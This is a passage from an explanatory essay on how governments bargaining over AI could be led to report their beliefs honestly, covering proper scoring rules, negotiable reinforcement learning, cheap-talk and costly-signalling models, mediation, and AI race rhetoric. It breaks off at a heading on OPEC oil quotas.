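A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on its report and what then happens. The rule is proper if the forecaster can't expect a higher score by misreporting its belief, and strictly proper if it expects a lower score whenever it misreports. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) lists the logarithmic rule among the most popular. In its simplest form, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The table shows the scores for a state that believes fast progress is 60% likely.

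| Report | Score if progress is fast | Score if progress is slow | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.98 |
| 100% | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

If the state believes *p* and reports *r*, its expected score is *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*). Raising *r* increases the first term at the rate *p*/*r* and reduces the second at (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*). These rates are equal only when *r* equals *p*, so the state maximizes its expected score by reporting what it believes. A state that was 60% confident had reason to claim certainty when a parliament averaged credences, but under this rule the same claim risks an unlimited penalty.

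Every proper rule can be drawn as a curve that bends upwards over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Each report corresponds to the straight line that touches the curve at the reported probability. The line's height at 1 is the score if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the score if it doesn't. The forecaster's expected score is the line's height at the probability it actually believes. No such line rises above the curve, so the expected score is highest when the line touches the curve at that probability, which happens when the report is honest.

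### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

All this assumes that the forecaster cares only about its score. Boutilier imagines a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely enough, and a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. The forecaster may overstate the chance of rain, accepting a lower score to get the hall the booking.

Governments would often be in the same position. Suppose state A wants a strict rule for the shared AI but privately thinks fast progress is only 20% likely. The states will adopt Strict if A reports at least 50%, and Permissive otherwise. Each point of A's score is worth $1 billion, and A values Strict at $6 billion more than Permissive. A's expected score is −0.50 if it reports honestly and −0.69 if it reports 50%. Lying therefore costs A about $0.19 billion and gains it $6 billion. The score still gives A a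 reason not to go above 50%, because a report of 60% would cost it another $0.14 billion without changing the rule.

Larger payments would not fully solve the problem, because the payments needed to deter a lie grow as A's belief gets closer to the threshold. If A believes 20%, each point would have to be worth about $31 billion to deter it from reporting 50%. If A believed 45%, reporting 50% would barely lower its expected score, so each point would have to be worth about $1.2 trillion.

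Boutilier's solution is for the partners to pay A its score minus the value to A of whatever decision they take. If they adopt Strict, A gains $6 billion from the decision but its payment falls by $6 billion, so only the score affects what it reports. Boutilier proves that every compensation rule that makes honest reporting the forecaster's best choice has this form.

A might refuse to take part and hope that the others adopt Strict anyway. To ensure that A takes part whatever it expects the others to do, the partners must guarantee it at least as much as its favourite decision would be worth to it. In the example, they would have to pay A about $6 billion whenever they adopted Permissive, and they would also have to pay B if B wanted Permissive and they adopted Strict. Boutilier finds that the cost seems bound to grow in proportion to the number of interested forecasters, and recommends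 asking experts whose interests are small or match those of the decision maker. But in a negotiation over AI, the best-informed governments are likely to be those with the most at stake.

The partners also need to know A's stakes, which A can misreport. If A convinces them that Strict is worth only $4 billion to it, they deduct $4 billion and A still gains $2 billion by swaying the decision. Boutilier shows that if the partners know each of A's values to within $2 billion, A can gain at most $4 billion by lying, or $2 billion if they make all their estimates in the same way, such as by taking the middle of each range. Steeper penalties also limit the size of the lie, but they must be four times as steep to halve Boutilier's limit on it.

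Small lies do little damage when there is a single decision maker, because they can change the decision only near the threshold, where both options are about equally good. They could do more damage among governments, because the threshold would be a compromise between them. A state that strongly preferred Permissive could lose heavily if A's forecast moved from 49% to 50%.

### Forecasts that never face a test

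A forecaster that cares only about its score may still steer a decision. In the problem Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied in 2010, a decision maker asks what would happen under each option and then chooses the one that looks best, so events test only the forecast for that option.

Suppose the states ask A how likely a serious accident is under Permissive and under Strict, and choose the rule with the lower figure. A believes the chance is 90% under Permissive and 50% under Strict. If A is honest, the states choose Strict, and A's expected logarithmic score is −0.69, because an event with a 50% chance is hard to predict. If A claims that the chance under Strict is 95%, they choose Permissive. A's honest forecast of 90% then has a higher expected score, −0.33, even though A has led the states to the rule it believes is more dangerous. The false claim about Strict is never tested, because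 Strict is not adopted.

Adapted scoring rules can keep one such forecaster honest. But Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule can keep several forecasters honest when they revise a shared forecast in turn and the group always takes the option that looks best.

Leaving the choice partly to chance can keep A from gaining by steering it. If the states adopt the worse-looking option one time in 20 and multiply its score by 20, while scaling up the other score slightly, both forecasts count fully on average. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) note in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that markets that choose between actions based on forecasts can reward honesty much as ordinary prediction markets do. But in the example, the states would have to accept a one-in-20 chance of adopting a rule that they expected to cause an accident.

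### Influence as the reward for accuracy

States that refuse to pay each other might agree to give more influence to those with better forecasting records. Many learning algorithms combine expert advice this way, by multiplying each expert's weight by a number that depends on its accuracy. Under the classic versions of these algorithms, experts who want influence can gain by misreporting their beliefs, according to *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020).

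Suppose states A and B start with equal weight. Once it is known whether an event happened, each state's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to that outcome, and the weights are rescaled to add up to 100%. B reports a 50% chance that the event will happen, while A believes the chance is 90%. If A reports 90%, it expects to end up with 59.5% of the weight. If it reports 100%, it expects 60%. Under the logarithmic score, A's penalty for reporting 100% would be unlimited if the event didn't happen, but under this rule A can lose only the weight it has.

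*Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) describes a simple remedy, which is to change weights in direct proportion to a proper score. A state then maximises its expected weight by maximising its expected score. Freeman and colleagues use a related method in which the experts in effect bet their weight against each other. On forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight, their algorithms performed about as well as the classic ones, so encouraging honesty did little harm to accuracy.

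Some of these guarantees cover only experts who look no further than the next round, whereas a government would think further ahead. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) recounts a result for experts who care about all later rounds. Under one standard algorithm, the largest misreport that could make sense shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of forecasts, so a hundred times as many forecasts would make it ten times smaller. This could work for monthly forecasts of chip production but offers little protection when forecasts are few. These results also assume that experts care only about future influence, not about the decision that today's forecast will affect.

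### A shared AI that settles bets

Negotiable reinforcement learning builds the same idea into an AI system with several owners. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, possibly nations, that want different things and disagree about what will happen. Before building the system, they want a plan that is Pareto-efficient by their own beliefs. Critch proves that the system must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs, and must update their weights as follows:

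new weight of a party ∝ its starting weight × the probability it gave to what the system has observed

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between owners who make different predictions about its colour, but the same numbers can describe computing capacity. States A and B each value all the capacity at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. A thinks fast progress is 90% likely, and B thinks it is 10% likely. They start with equal weights.

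If progress is fast, A's weight rises to 90% and B's falls to 10%. The weighted total is then 27 if A gets everything and 20 if the two split equally, so the system gives A everything. If progress is slow, B gets everything. Each state expects 27 from this plan and 20 from an equal split. No fixed weights could produce the same plan, because a system gives everything to A only if A's weight is above two thirds, and everything to B only if A's weight is below one third.

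The logarithm of the factor that multiplies A's weight in the update is A's logarithmic score for the forecast, so a forecast that misstates A's credence lowers the expected logarithm of that factor. But A wants capacity, and it can get more by lying.

Suppose A claims that fast progress is only 50% likely. If progress is fast, A's weight rises to 83% and it still gets everything. If progress is slow, its weight falls only to 36%, which is enough for an equal split. By its true beliefs, A now expects 29 instead of 27, and B expects 18. The table shows the results when either or both states lie this way.

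| | B is honest | B claims 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | A 27, B 27 | A 18, B 29 |
| A claims 50% | A 29, B 18 | A 20, B 20 |

Each state is tempted here to understate its confidence, because a state that sounds unsure loses less when it is wrong. Each does better by claiming 50%, whatever its partner does. If both do so, the weights never change and the gains from the bet disappear.

The rule therefore penalises error without making honesty optimal. The example shows that one referee was too optimistic in the published reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), a later paper on the method. The referee wrote that the method removes the problem of cheating because parties gain from a model that predicts well. Critch lists how to give parties an incentive to be honest as an unsolved problem, and warns that they might overstate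 their fallbacks or distort their beliefs to exaggerate how much the system's decisions affect them. Critch and Russell, who see implications for treaties, assume in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) that the parties know each other's beliefs, and call this assumption critical.

The control swaps that Bahel and Sprumont describe would give both states 27 in this example without rewarding lies, because the terms are fixed in advance. But they couldn't produce an equal split if the states agreed about the odds.

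### Whether a losing state would stay

Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the idea in a small simulated world. An agent with two owners moved across a grid of frozen squares, where each owner had a different goal. The first owner believed that every move would succeed, and the second believed that a fifth of them would slip. When moves always succeeded, the agent set off towards the second owner's goal but turned towards the first owner's after eight moves. Each success had multiplied the first owner's relative weight by 1.25, so it had grown about sixfold. In a world where moves could slip, the agent slipped on its first move. The first owner's weight fell permanently to zero because it had thought a slip impossible.

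The experiment also estimated how the losing owner would see its prospects. The second owner expected a good result until the agent turned, and then became much less optimistic. In the other run, the first owner lost all hope at the first slip. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that parties in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. Their simulated owners couldn't leave, but a government might be able to withdraw its chips, data or staff. Another referee doubted that people would accept such a plan, since they often prefer a fairer result to an efficient one that favours somebody else.

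A minimum weight for each state could make the arrangement more acceptable. In the capacity example, a minimum of 20% would change nothing, because the winner would still have more than two thirds of the weight. But a minimum above one third would always produce an equal split, so the states would lose all the gain from betting. The minimum would probably have to be high enough to matter to a government that had just lost, which makes large bets hard to sustain.

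### Ordinary bets

States could also bet with each other without a shared AI. Suppose A thinks fast progress is 60% likely and B thinks it is 20% likely. If B sells A a contract for $40 million that pays $100 million if progress is fast, each expects to gain $20 million. As in other sales, the buyer has a reason to offer less than it is willing to pay, and the seller has a reason to ask for more than it would accept.

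Bets may be more useful for exposing false claims. If a state announces a 60% chance while believing 20%, its partners can offer it the contract for $50 million. If the state buys, it expects to lose $30 million, and if it refuses, the partners have reason to doubt its claim. But a state that would gain $6 billion from the strict rule would accept a $30 million loss to seem sincere. The bet therefore has to be large compared with what the state stands to gain from the decision, and a cautious government might refuse a bet of that size even if it were telling the truth.

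### Early agreements

States can gain from an agreement about an uncertain future even if they agree on the odds. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026; AGI is artificial general intelligence) considers deals that states or individuals might make before an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress. In its main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining overwhelming power. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1 unit. Each values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, so each would accept anything over 100 guaranteed units instead of the gamble. Meeting both minimums takes 200 units, which leaves 9,800 to share.

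This surplus shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer, to about 6,000 units when one side has a 90% chance of winning and about 900 when it has a 99% chance. Forethought shows that waiting reduces the expected surplus whatever the current odds. The leading side may want to hold out for better terms, but the trailing side can offer it enough to settle now. Forethought also argues that a deal would leave power less concentrated and preserve more moral diversity.

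Early talks also leave the states with less private information to misrepresent, since neither knows much yet about who will win, but each can still overstate its chances. If one government claims a 95% chance of winning, it appears to need at least 6,310 units. A partner that still thought the odds were even would have reason to accept that demand, because it needs only 100 units. If both governments claimed 95%, their demands would exceed the total and the talks would fail. A successful deal would prevent the race that could have tested these claims.

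One argument against early deals is that governments would be making decisions with very long-lasting effects before they had thought enough about their values or understood what they were giving up. Forethought compares this with the vouchers for shares of national wealth that Russia gave its citizens in the 1990s. Most people sold them almost at once for very little, which left a small group of insiders with enormous wealth.

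Enforcement is another serious problem. A state that is confident it could take nearly everything has a strong reason to break the agreement, and no higher authority can stop it. Forethought suggests that the states could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, or build AI systems that enforce the terms even against their owners. These methods require each side to see what the other is doing, and some are untested.

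An agreement could also expire or cover only some resources. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, which arguably let states sign it while nobody knew what Antarctica was worth. But as a deadline approaches, states may race for the strongest position in the next talks. Forethought leans towards allowing some early deals with safeguards, such as limits on how much anyone can stake and ways to cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when made. It seems better for states to start by dividing a limited share of future resources than to divide all of them permanently, since a mistake or a successful bluff would do less damage.

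### When the test comes too late

Scoring a forecast deters lying only if someone can still collect the penalty once the outcome is known. If A wins a strict rule by exaggerating the chance of fast progress within ten years, the government that made the forecast may be out of office when the ten years are up. If the rule has made A much more powerful by then, A may refuse to pay. Deposits would help with ordinary debts, but probably not if the decision permanently changed the balance of power.

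Scoring rules work even less well for forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose a state believes there is a 20% chance of an accident that would destroy the institutions that administer the scores. Under the logarithmic rule, it would be penalized only if the accident didn't happen, and the penalty would be smallest if it had reported a risk of zero. Every state would therefore have an incentive to deny the danger, even though the rule is meant to reward honesty.

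The states could instead score forecasts of nearer events, such as chip production or the results of safety tests, and use the record to judge forecasts of distant ones. But a government could forecast small matters honestly for years to build up trust, then lie about the decision that matters most.

Testing a state's forecasts against events may also lead it to state a modest probability and exaggerate the size of the loss instead. This incentive grows as its partners score the forecasts more strictly.

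### Credences in values

When no event can settle a question, a scoring rule can compare people's answers with each other. Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum for this purpose in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. A respondent scores higher for predicting accurately and for giving an answer that is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose 1,000 officials are asked whether they have serious doubts about their country's values. They all predict that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Each yes then scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and each no scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. The method relies on people treating their own view as evidence about others' views. Someone with doubts tends to think doubts are more common than other people expect, and so expects an honest yes to score higher than a no.

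Peer prediction uses one party's answer to forecast another's, then scores that forecast. Suppose everyone knows that a state with doubts has a 70% chance of facing a partner with doubts, and that a confident state has a 40% chance. The rule then forecasts a 70% chance that B will report doubts if A reports doubts, and a 40% chance if A reports confidence. When B is honest and A has doubts, A expects a logarithmic score of −0.61 for admitting them and −0.79 for denying them. Honesty is therefore A's best response to an honest partner.

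However, if both states always claim to be confident, each scores −0.51, better than either could expect if both were honest. Neither can gain by being the first to admit doubts. Two governments could easily agree to always claim confidence, and they would also keep the seats that go to confident states.

The other assumptions are also hard to meet with a small group of governments. The proof that the truth serum works requires enough respondents that no single answer changes the totals much, but with three states each answer is a third of the total. Both methods usually also need a common prior, meaning that all parties would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) uses this assumption to show that better-informed people predict others' answers more accurately. Rival governments may disagree widely about how common doubt is,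 and a state's doubts about its own values may reveal nothing about its partner's. The methods also assume that respondents care more about getting a high score than about influencing the decision. Boutilier's deduction could in principle correct for this, but only if the partners already knew the state's stakes.

Forethought suggests that people could bet on moral questions and let a trusted future AI model judge the result. The model's judgment would be an event that could test a stated credence. However, the bet would show only what a state expected the model to conclude, and a government might remain committed to its values even if it expected the model to rule against them. The states would also have to agree on the model and the wording of the question, and each would push for the choices most likely to favour its own values.

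## Why governments' statements are doubted and what makes them credible

Governments bargaining over AI will make many claims that events cannot confirm or refute before their negotiating partners have to decide what to do. One government may say that it would rather leave the talks than accept inspections, and another may say that a rival is close to a dangerous breakthrough. Their negotiating partners must judge how far to believe such claims. Political scientists have studied this problem mostly by asking why states go to war.

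War destroys things that both sides value, so two states could both gain by settling on something close to the war's likely result instead of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his two main answers is that each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and may gain by misrepresenting them. The other is that states can't always trust each other to keep a bargain, even when each knows the other's strength and resolve.

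### A claim that anyone would make

Suppose states A and B must divide 100 units of computing capacity, and A makes a single offer. If the talks fail, A gets 40. B gets 40 if it is resolute, meaning that it can bear the burden of going alone, and 20 if it isn't. Only B knows whether it is resolute. A can offer 40, which B will accept either way, and keep 60. Or A can offer 20, which B will accept only if it is irresolute. A then gets 80 if B accepts and 40 if B refuses. If *q* is the chance that B is resolute, the low offer gives A 80 − 40*q* on average, which is more than 60 whenever *q* is below one half.

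Suppose A puts the chance at 30%. It offers 20 and expects to get 68 on average. Three times in ten the talks fail and each state gets 40, although an offer of 40 would have given A 60 and left B no worse off. Offering 20 was still the better choice given what A knew, because 68 is more than 60.

A can't find out whether B is resolute by asking. An irresolute B would get 40 instead of 20 if A believed it was resolute, so both kinds of B will claim to be. A learns nothing from the claim and still offers 20. Fearon proves this for a more general model. If an announcement doesn't itself affect payoffs and A doesn't choose among its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war stays the same.

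He finds the same problem in July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to sound tough whether or not it would fight. Three days earlier, Germany's secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany was hiding its position too. Its chancellor didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do and pretended to go along with a British plan for a peace conference. Britain's foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had become harder for Germany and Austria.

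A state may also have an advantage that it would lose by revealing. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and they refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much their own army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

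AI could create many secrets of this kind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so rival governments may each expect to prevail. They add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. The attacker would lose this advantage if it revealed the attack.

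### When words carry information

Cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that carry no direct penalty or benefit for the speaker, can still convey information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much it can convey when the speaker and the listener partly agree about what should be done.

Suppose A has tested the shared AI and knows how dangerous it is on a scale from 0 to 100, and B thinks every level equally likely. B will decide how strict the rule is and wants its strictness to equal the danger, while A wants it 10 points higher. If B took A's figures at face value, A would overstate the danger by 10 points. But B can believe A if A says only whether the danger is above or below 30. B then sets the rule at the middle of the range A reports, which is 65 or 15. If the danger is exactly 30, A wants a rule of 40, which is 25 points from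 both. A prefers 15 if the danger is lower and 65 if it is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

Sobel and Crawford showed that in equilibrium the speaker always reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, so a vague warning can deserve more belief than an exact one. Under the formula for a similar example in Wolitzky's MIT course notes (*Lecture 4*, 2024), each range is wider than the one below it by four times the speaker's bias. A bias of 5 points would allow three ranges, and with a bias of 25 or more, A could say nothing believable. A can be more precise about small dangers than about large ones, because B suspects it only of exaggerating.

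A speaker who wants the same outcome regardless of the facts can still be credible when comparing options. Wolitzky retells an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller wants a customer to buy one of two goods and doesn't care which. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and this advice raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Likewise, a state that always wanted its partners to spend more on AI safety could credibly tell them which of two dangers was worse, as long as it didn't care which one they spent the money on.

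Talk can also help when states are unsure what their partners want rather than how much they want it. *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* finds that in such cases costless messages can prevent a war. A government that feared AI-designed weapons and one that feared mass unemployment would want different rules, and neither would gain much by pretending to share the other's fear.

If two speakers know the facts, the listener can compare their accounts. Suppose A and C both know how dangerous the system is, and if their accounts disagree, B will do something that both dislike. Each then does best to tell the truth if it expects the other to. Wolitzky warns that a listener may not have such a punishment available, and two allied governments could agree on a story beforehand.

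In all these examples, the speaker can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts them with models in which a speaker can withhold evidence but can't forge it. If A could show B authentic test results but didn't, B would wonder whether the results were bad. States should prefer such evidence to any statement wherever they can arrange for it.

### Making a false claim expensive

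When a state can't prove a claim, it can take a step that it would be unwilling to take if the claim were false. Fearon lists five common ones: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public statements that would hurt a leader at home if they turned out to be false.

The simplest way for a state to make its claim credible is to spend money it can't get back. Suppose a strict safety rule is worth 30 to a state that really fears an accident and 10 to a state that only wants to burden its rivals. Both will say they fear an accident. But if the partners adopt the rule only after the state has spent 15 on something of no other use to it, only the state that fears an accident will pay.

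This works because the sincere state values the prize more, but that isn't always true. In the computing example, a resolute B gains nothing from an offer of 40, because it would get 40 anyway. An irresolute B gains 20 from the same offer, so it would spend almost 20 to look resolute. A partner that sees a government spend heavily should therefore ask which kind of government would find the expense worthwhile.

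A public commitment, by contrast, changes what a government will do without revealing whether it was resolute to begin with. Suppose B's leader promises voters never to accept less than 40, and breaking the promise would leave B at least 20 worse off. Even an irresolute B will now refuse a lower offer, so A does best to offer 40. An irresolute B has the most to gain from making such a promise. A can make one too, but if it promises its own voters at least 70, the two promises add up to 110 and the talks fail.

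Leaders with nothing to fear from voters or rivals at home can't use this method. Fearon suggests they may have to rely on their country's reputation or on costly military measures. Military measures that convince an opponent often do so by creating a real risk of war.

Concern for its reputation can keep a state honest if it expects more disputes like the current one, because a failed bluff makes its next warning less credible. But the same concern can also give it reason to exaggerate. A government may refuse a reasonable deal to avoid looking weak in later disputes, which is how some people explain the American wars in Korea and Vietnam. States negotiating a series of AI agreements might likewise reject a reasonable deal over a minor clause.

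The size of a demand can carry information even when a state loses nothing by making it. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) analyses a model much like Fearon's, except that both sides share the benefits of avoiding conflict. In that model, a larger demand leads an opponent to think that the state is more willing to fight for a better outcome. The computing example is an extreme case, because A takes the whole benefit of a deal whenever it guesses B's type correctly. Words could probably matter more in real negotiations over AI.

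### What no bargaining procedure can avoid

A better procedure, with more rounds of offers or a panel to hear both sides, may not remove the problem. Jeffrey Banks showed in 1990 that when only one side has private information, a stronger informed state gets at least as much from a peaceful settlement as a weaker one, whatever the procedure. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, extended the analysis to disputes in which both sides have private information. They used the revelation principle, described earlier, to cover every possible procedure in which either state can still reject the result and fight.

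They proved that a procedure that never ends in conflict must give resolute and irresolute states the same terms on average. If resolute states got more, irresolute ones would copy whatever they did, since nothing would deter them. In the computing example, A can rule out failure only by giving B 40 whether B is resolute or irresolute.

How serious misrepresentation is depends on what the states don't know. Suppose everyone agrees that each side would win half the time, but each hides how much a fight would harm it. Both sides would then do better with an equal split than by fighting, however large or small that harm is. A procedure that proposed the split and ignored all claims of resolve would keep the peace.

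Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. Suppose each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. In a conflict over 100 units, a strong state would expect to win 90 against a weak one, two equally strong states would expect 50 each, and each side would lose 5 units by fighting. A strong state therefore expects an average of 65 from a conflict after losses, and won't accept a settlement that gives it less on average. Because weak states can pose as strong ones, a procedure that always kept the peace would have to give every state at least 65 on average, or 130 for the two of them, which is more than the 100 available.

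No sequence of offers, hearings or votes can solve this problem. An outsider could solve it by adding 30 units, perhaps in chips or money. It would also disappear if a conflict reduced each side's payoff by at least 20 units, because even strong states would then accept 50. Governments that don't know how capable each other's AI systems are will be uncertain about each other's strength, so they should expect the harder version of the problem.

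### What a mediator can add

A mediator cannot enforce a settlement, but can hear each side's secrets separately. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, found that this can be enough for a mediator to do as well as an arbitrator whose decisions are binding.

Round numbers can illustrate their model. Two states are disputing 100 units, and a conflict would destroy 20 of them. Each state has a 60% chance of being strong. In a conflict, two states of equal strength would get 40 each, while a strong state facing a weak one would get 70 and the weak one 10. A strong state therefore expects 52 from a conflict and would reject a 50-50 split.

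The mediator asks each state in private whether it is strong, then follows a plan that both know in advance.

| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Two times in three, proposes 70 for the strong state and 30 for the weak one; otherwise proposes an equal split |
| Both strong | Four times in nine, proposes an equal split; otherwise quits, and conflict follows |

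A weak state that claims to be strong will get more from a weak opponent, but it may end up fighting a strong one. It expects 42 whether it lies or not, so it has no reason to lie. A strong state that receives a proposal for an equal split can't tell whether its opponent is weak. There is a one in three chance that it is, so fighting is worth 50 on average, no more than the proposal. If the strong state knew that its opponent was weak, it would fight, because it would expect to get 70.

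Under this plan, conflict breaks out 20% of the time, and an arbitrator who could impose settlements would do no better. If the states instead told each other directly how strong they were, every strong state would insist on 70 from a weak opponent. Weak states would then be more tempted to claim to be strong, and deterring them would take more conflict between strong states. Under the best honest plan for simple direct talks, conflict breaks out 30% of the time.

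This mediator must be willing to quit even when both states would gain from a deal, just as the mediator in Myerson's sale had to let some trades fail. Hörner and colleagues accept that mediators who can't commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks. States would find that commitment hard to believe in a dispute over AI that might end in catastrophe. In related work, Fey and Ramsay find that mediation also adds nothing when states have private information about the costs of war but the odds of winning are known.

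### Certainty that the evidence did not support

Britain's case for invading Iraq shows how a government can overstate its confidence without clearly lying. In the foreword to the government's September 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion in March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles.

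The Iraq Inquiry, an official investigation led by John Chilcot, reported in 2016 that the government had presented the threat from these weapons with unjustified certainty. The intelligence had not established Blair's claim beyond doubt. But the Inquiry did not question whether Blair believed it, and it found no evidence that his office had improperly influenced the dossier's text.

This is therefore a documented case of overstated credence but not of strategic misrepresentation. The difference mattered little to those who relied on the claim. A costly signal would not have protected them either, because such signals can show that a government means what it says but not that it is right. Britain backed its claim by going to war, which is about as costly as a signal can be.

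According to Fearon, one reason honest governments may disagree is that a question can be so complex that analysts with the same information answer it differently. He doesn't count this as a fully rational explanation for war, but it is a plausible explanation for disagreements about AI. A government that puts the chance of fast progress at 90% when its partners say 20% may just have listened to different experts.

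### What governments say about AI

American statements about AI have put more emphasis on competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that President Biden, in his farewell address in January 2025, warned that without safeguards AI could create new threats, but insisted that America, not China, must lead. Senators from both parties spoke of beating China at a hearing that May. In July the Trump administration published an action plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes the plan's statement that it is "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else.

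Other governments also changed their emphasis or presented themselves differently. Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety in 2023, but in February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That month, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI and warned against letting it become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

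Several governments have ruled out letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automation, and suggest that weaker states that were losing ground might find automation attractive. Outsiders would also struggle to verify compliance, since satellites can't detect what software a command centre is running.

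None of this shows that any of these governments was insincere, but a government could make each kind of statement for honest or strategic reasons.

| Statement | A sincere reason | A strategic reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous and everyone should slow down | It fears an accident | It is behind and wants time to catch up |
| The dangers are exaggerated | It has looked at the evidence and disagrees | It is ahead and doesn't want limits |
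| Our rival is racing to dominate | Its intelligence points that way | It wants support at home for spending or deregulation |
| We are not racing | It has other priorities | It doesn't want to provoke its rival |
| We will never accept inspections | They would expose military secrets | It wants a higher price for accepting them |

A partner should change its mind about a government's sincerity only if sincere and insincere governments would behave differently. Suppose the partner initially thinks a government is 50% likely to be sincere. If 90% of sincere governments and 90% of insincere ones would issue the same warning, the estimate stays at 50% after the warning. Suppose the government also halts a valuable project of its own, which 60% of sincere governments would do but only 10% of insincere ones. The estimate then rises to 86%.

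A change of position doesn't reveal much either. The American shift in 2025 followed an election, and new leaders may honestly see things differently from their predecessors. A government may also revise its view because the technology or its bargaining position has changed.

### Is there an AI race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, calls the story that the United States and China are racing for global dominance largely a fiction, in a 2025 passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, he argues, but the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West and don't match how China talks about AI or develops it. Many prominent people who promote the story stand to gain from it through investment or looser regulation. In *China isn't racing to artificial general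 intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he argues that the real competition is among American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of his co-authors, describes how technology companies have promoted the story in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings.

An article in Lawfare rejects the idea of a race for different reasons. It argues that military AI has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy each other's advances, so the race metaphor misleads even if both countries are competing hard.

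Having something to gain from a claim doesn't make it false. An executive who truly feared Chinese dominance would say much the same as one who wanted a subsidy. *Against racing to AGI* agrees that no race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is under way but accepts that some people seem to believe one has started. It also reports an argument from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that a more democratic world requires democratic countries to reach AGI first, which doesn't depend on what China is doing now.

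China's quieter language is hard to interpret too. A country with no interest in a race would avoid talking about one, but so might a country that was behind and didn't want to alarm the leader. China's actions are better evidence than its silence, and here Ó hÉigeartaigh has some support. Rendall and colleagues, writing more than a year later, also conclude that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

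A state may rush to develop a technology even when its rival isn't competing, because it has reason to doubt the rival's denials. Suppose states A and B could each develop a technology worth 100 to whoever gets it first, and B can pay 20 to speed up its work. If A is level with B, hurrying raises B's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, a gain worth 40, which is more than hurrying costs. If A is far ahead, the gain is worth only 10, and if A isn't competing, B can win without hurrying. So when A is level, it benefits if B believes it is either far ahead or not competing. B knows this and may believe neither claim. If A truthfully says it isn't competing, B may hurry anyway, perhaps cutting back on safety tests.

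Better evidence would help with that mistake, but not with Fearon's other cause of war, states' inability to make binding promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both causes apply to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and that the second is more serious. A government that honestly states its intentions today still can't guarantee how it, or its successor, will behave with much greater power.

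## International cases in which shares followed self-reported numbers

A government whose statements are not trusted can offer its partners figures instead. Governments have bargained over oil output, satellite orbits and emission permits using figures they supplied themselves, and in all three cases the figures appeared inflated.

### Oil reserves and OPEC quotas

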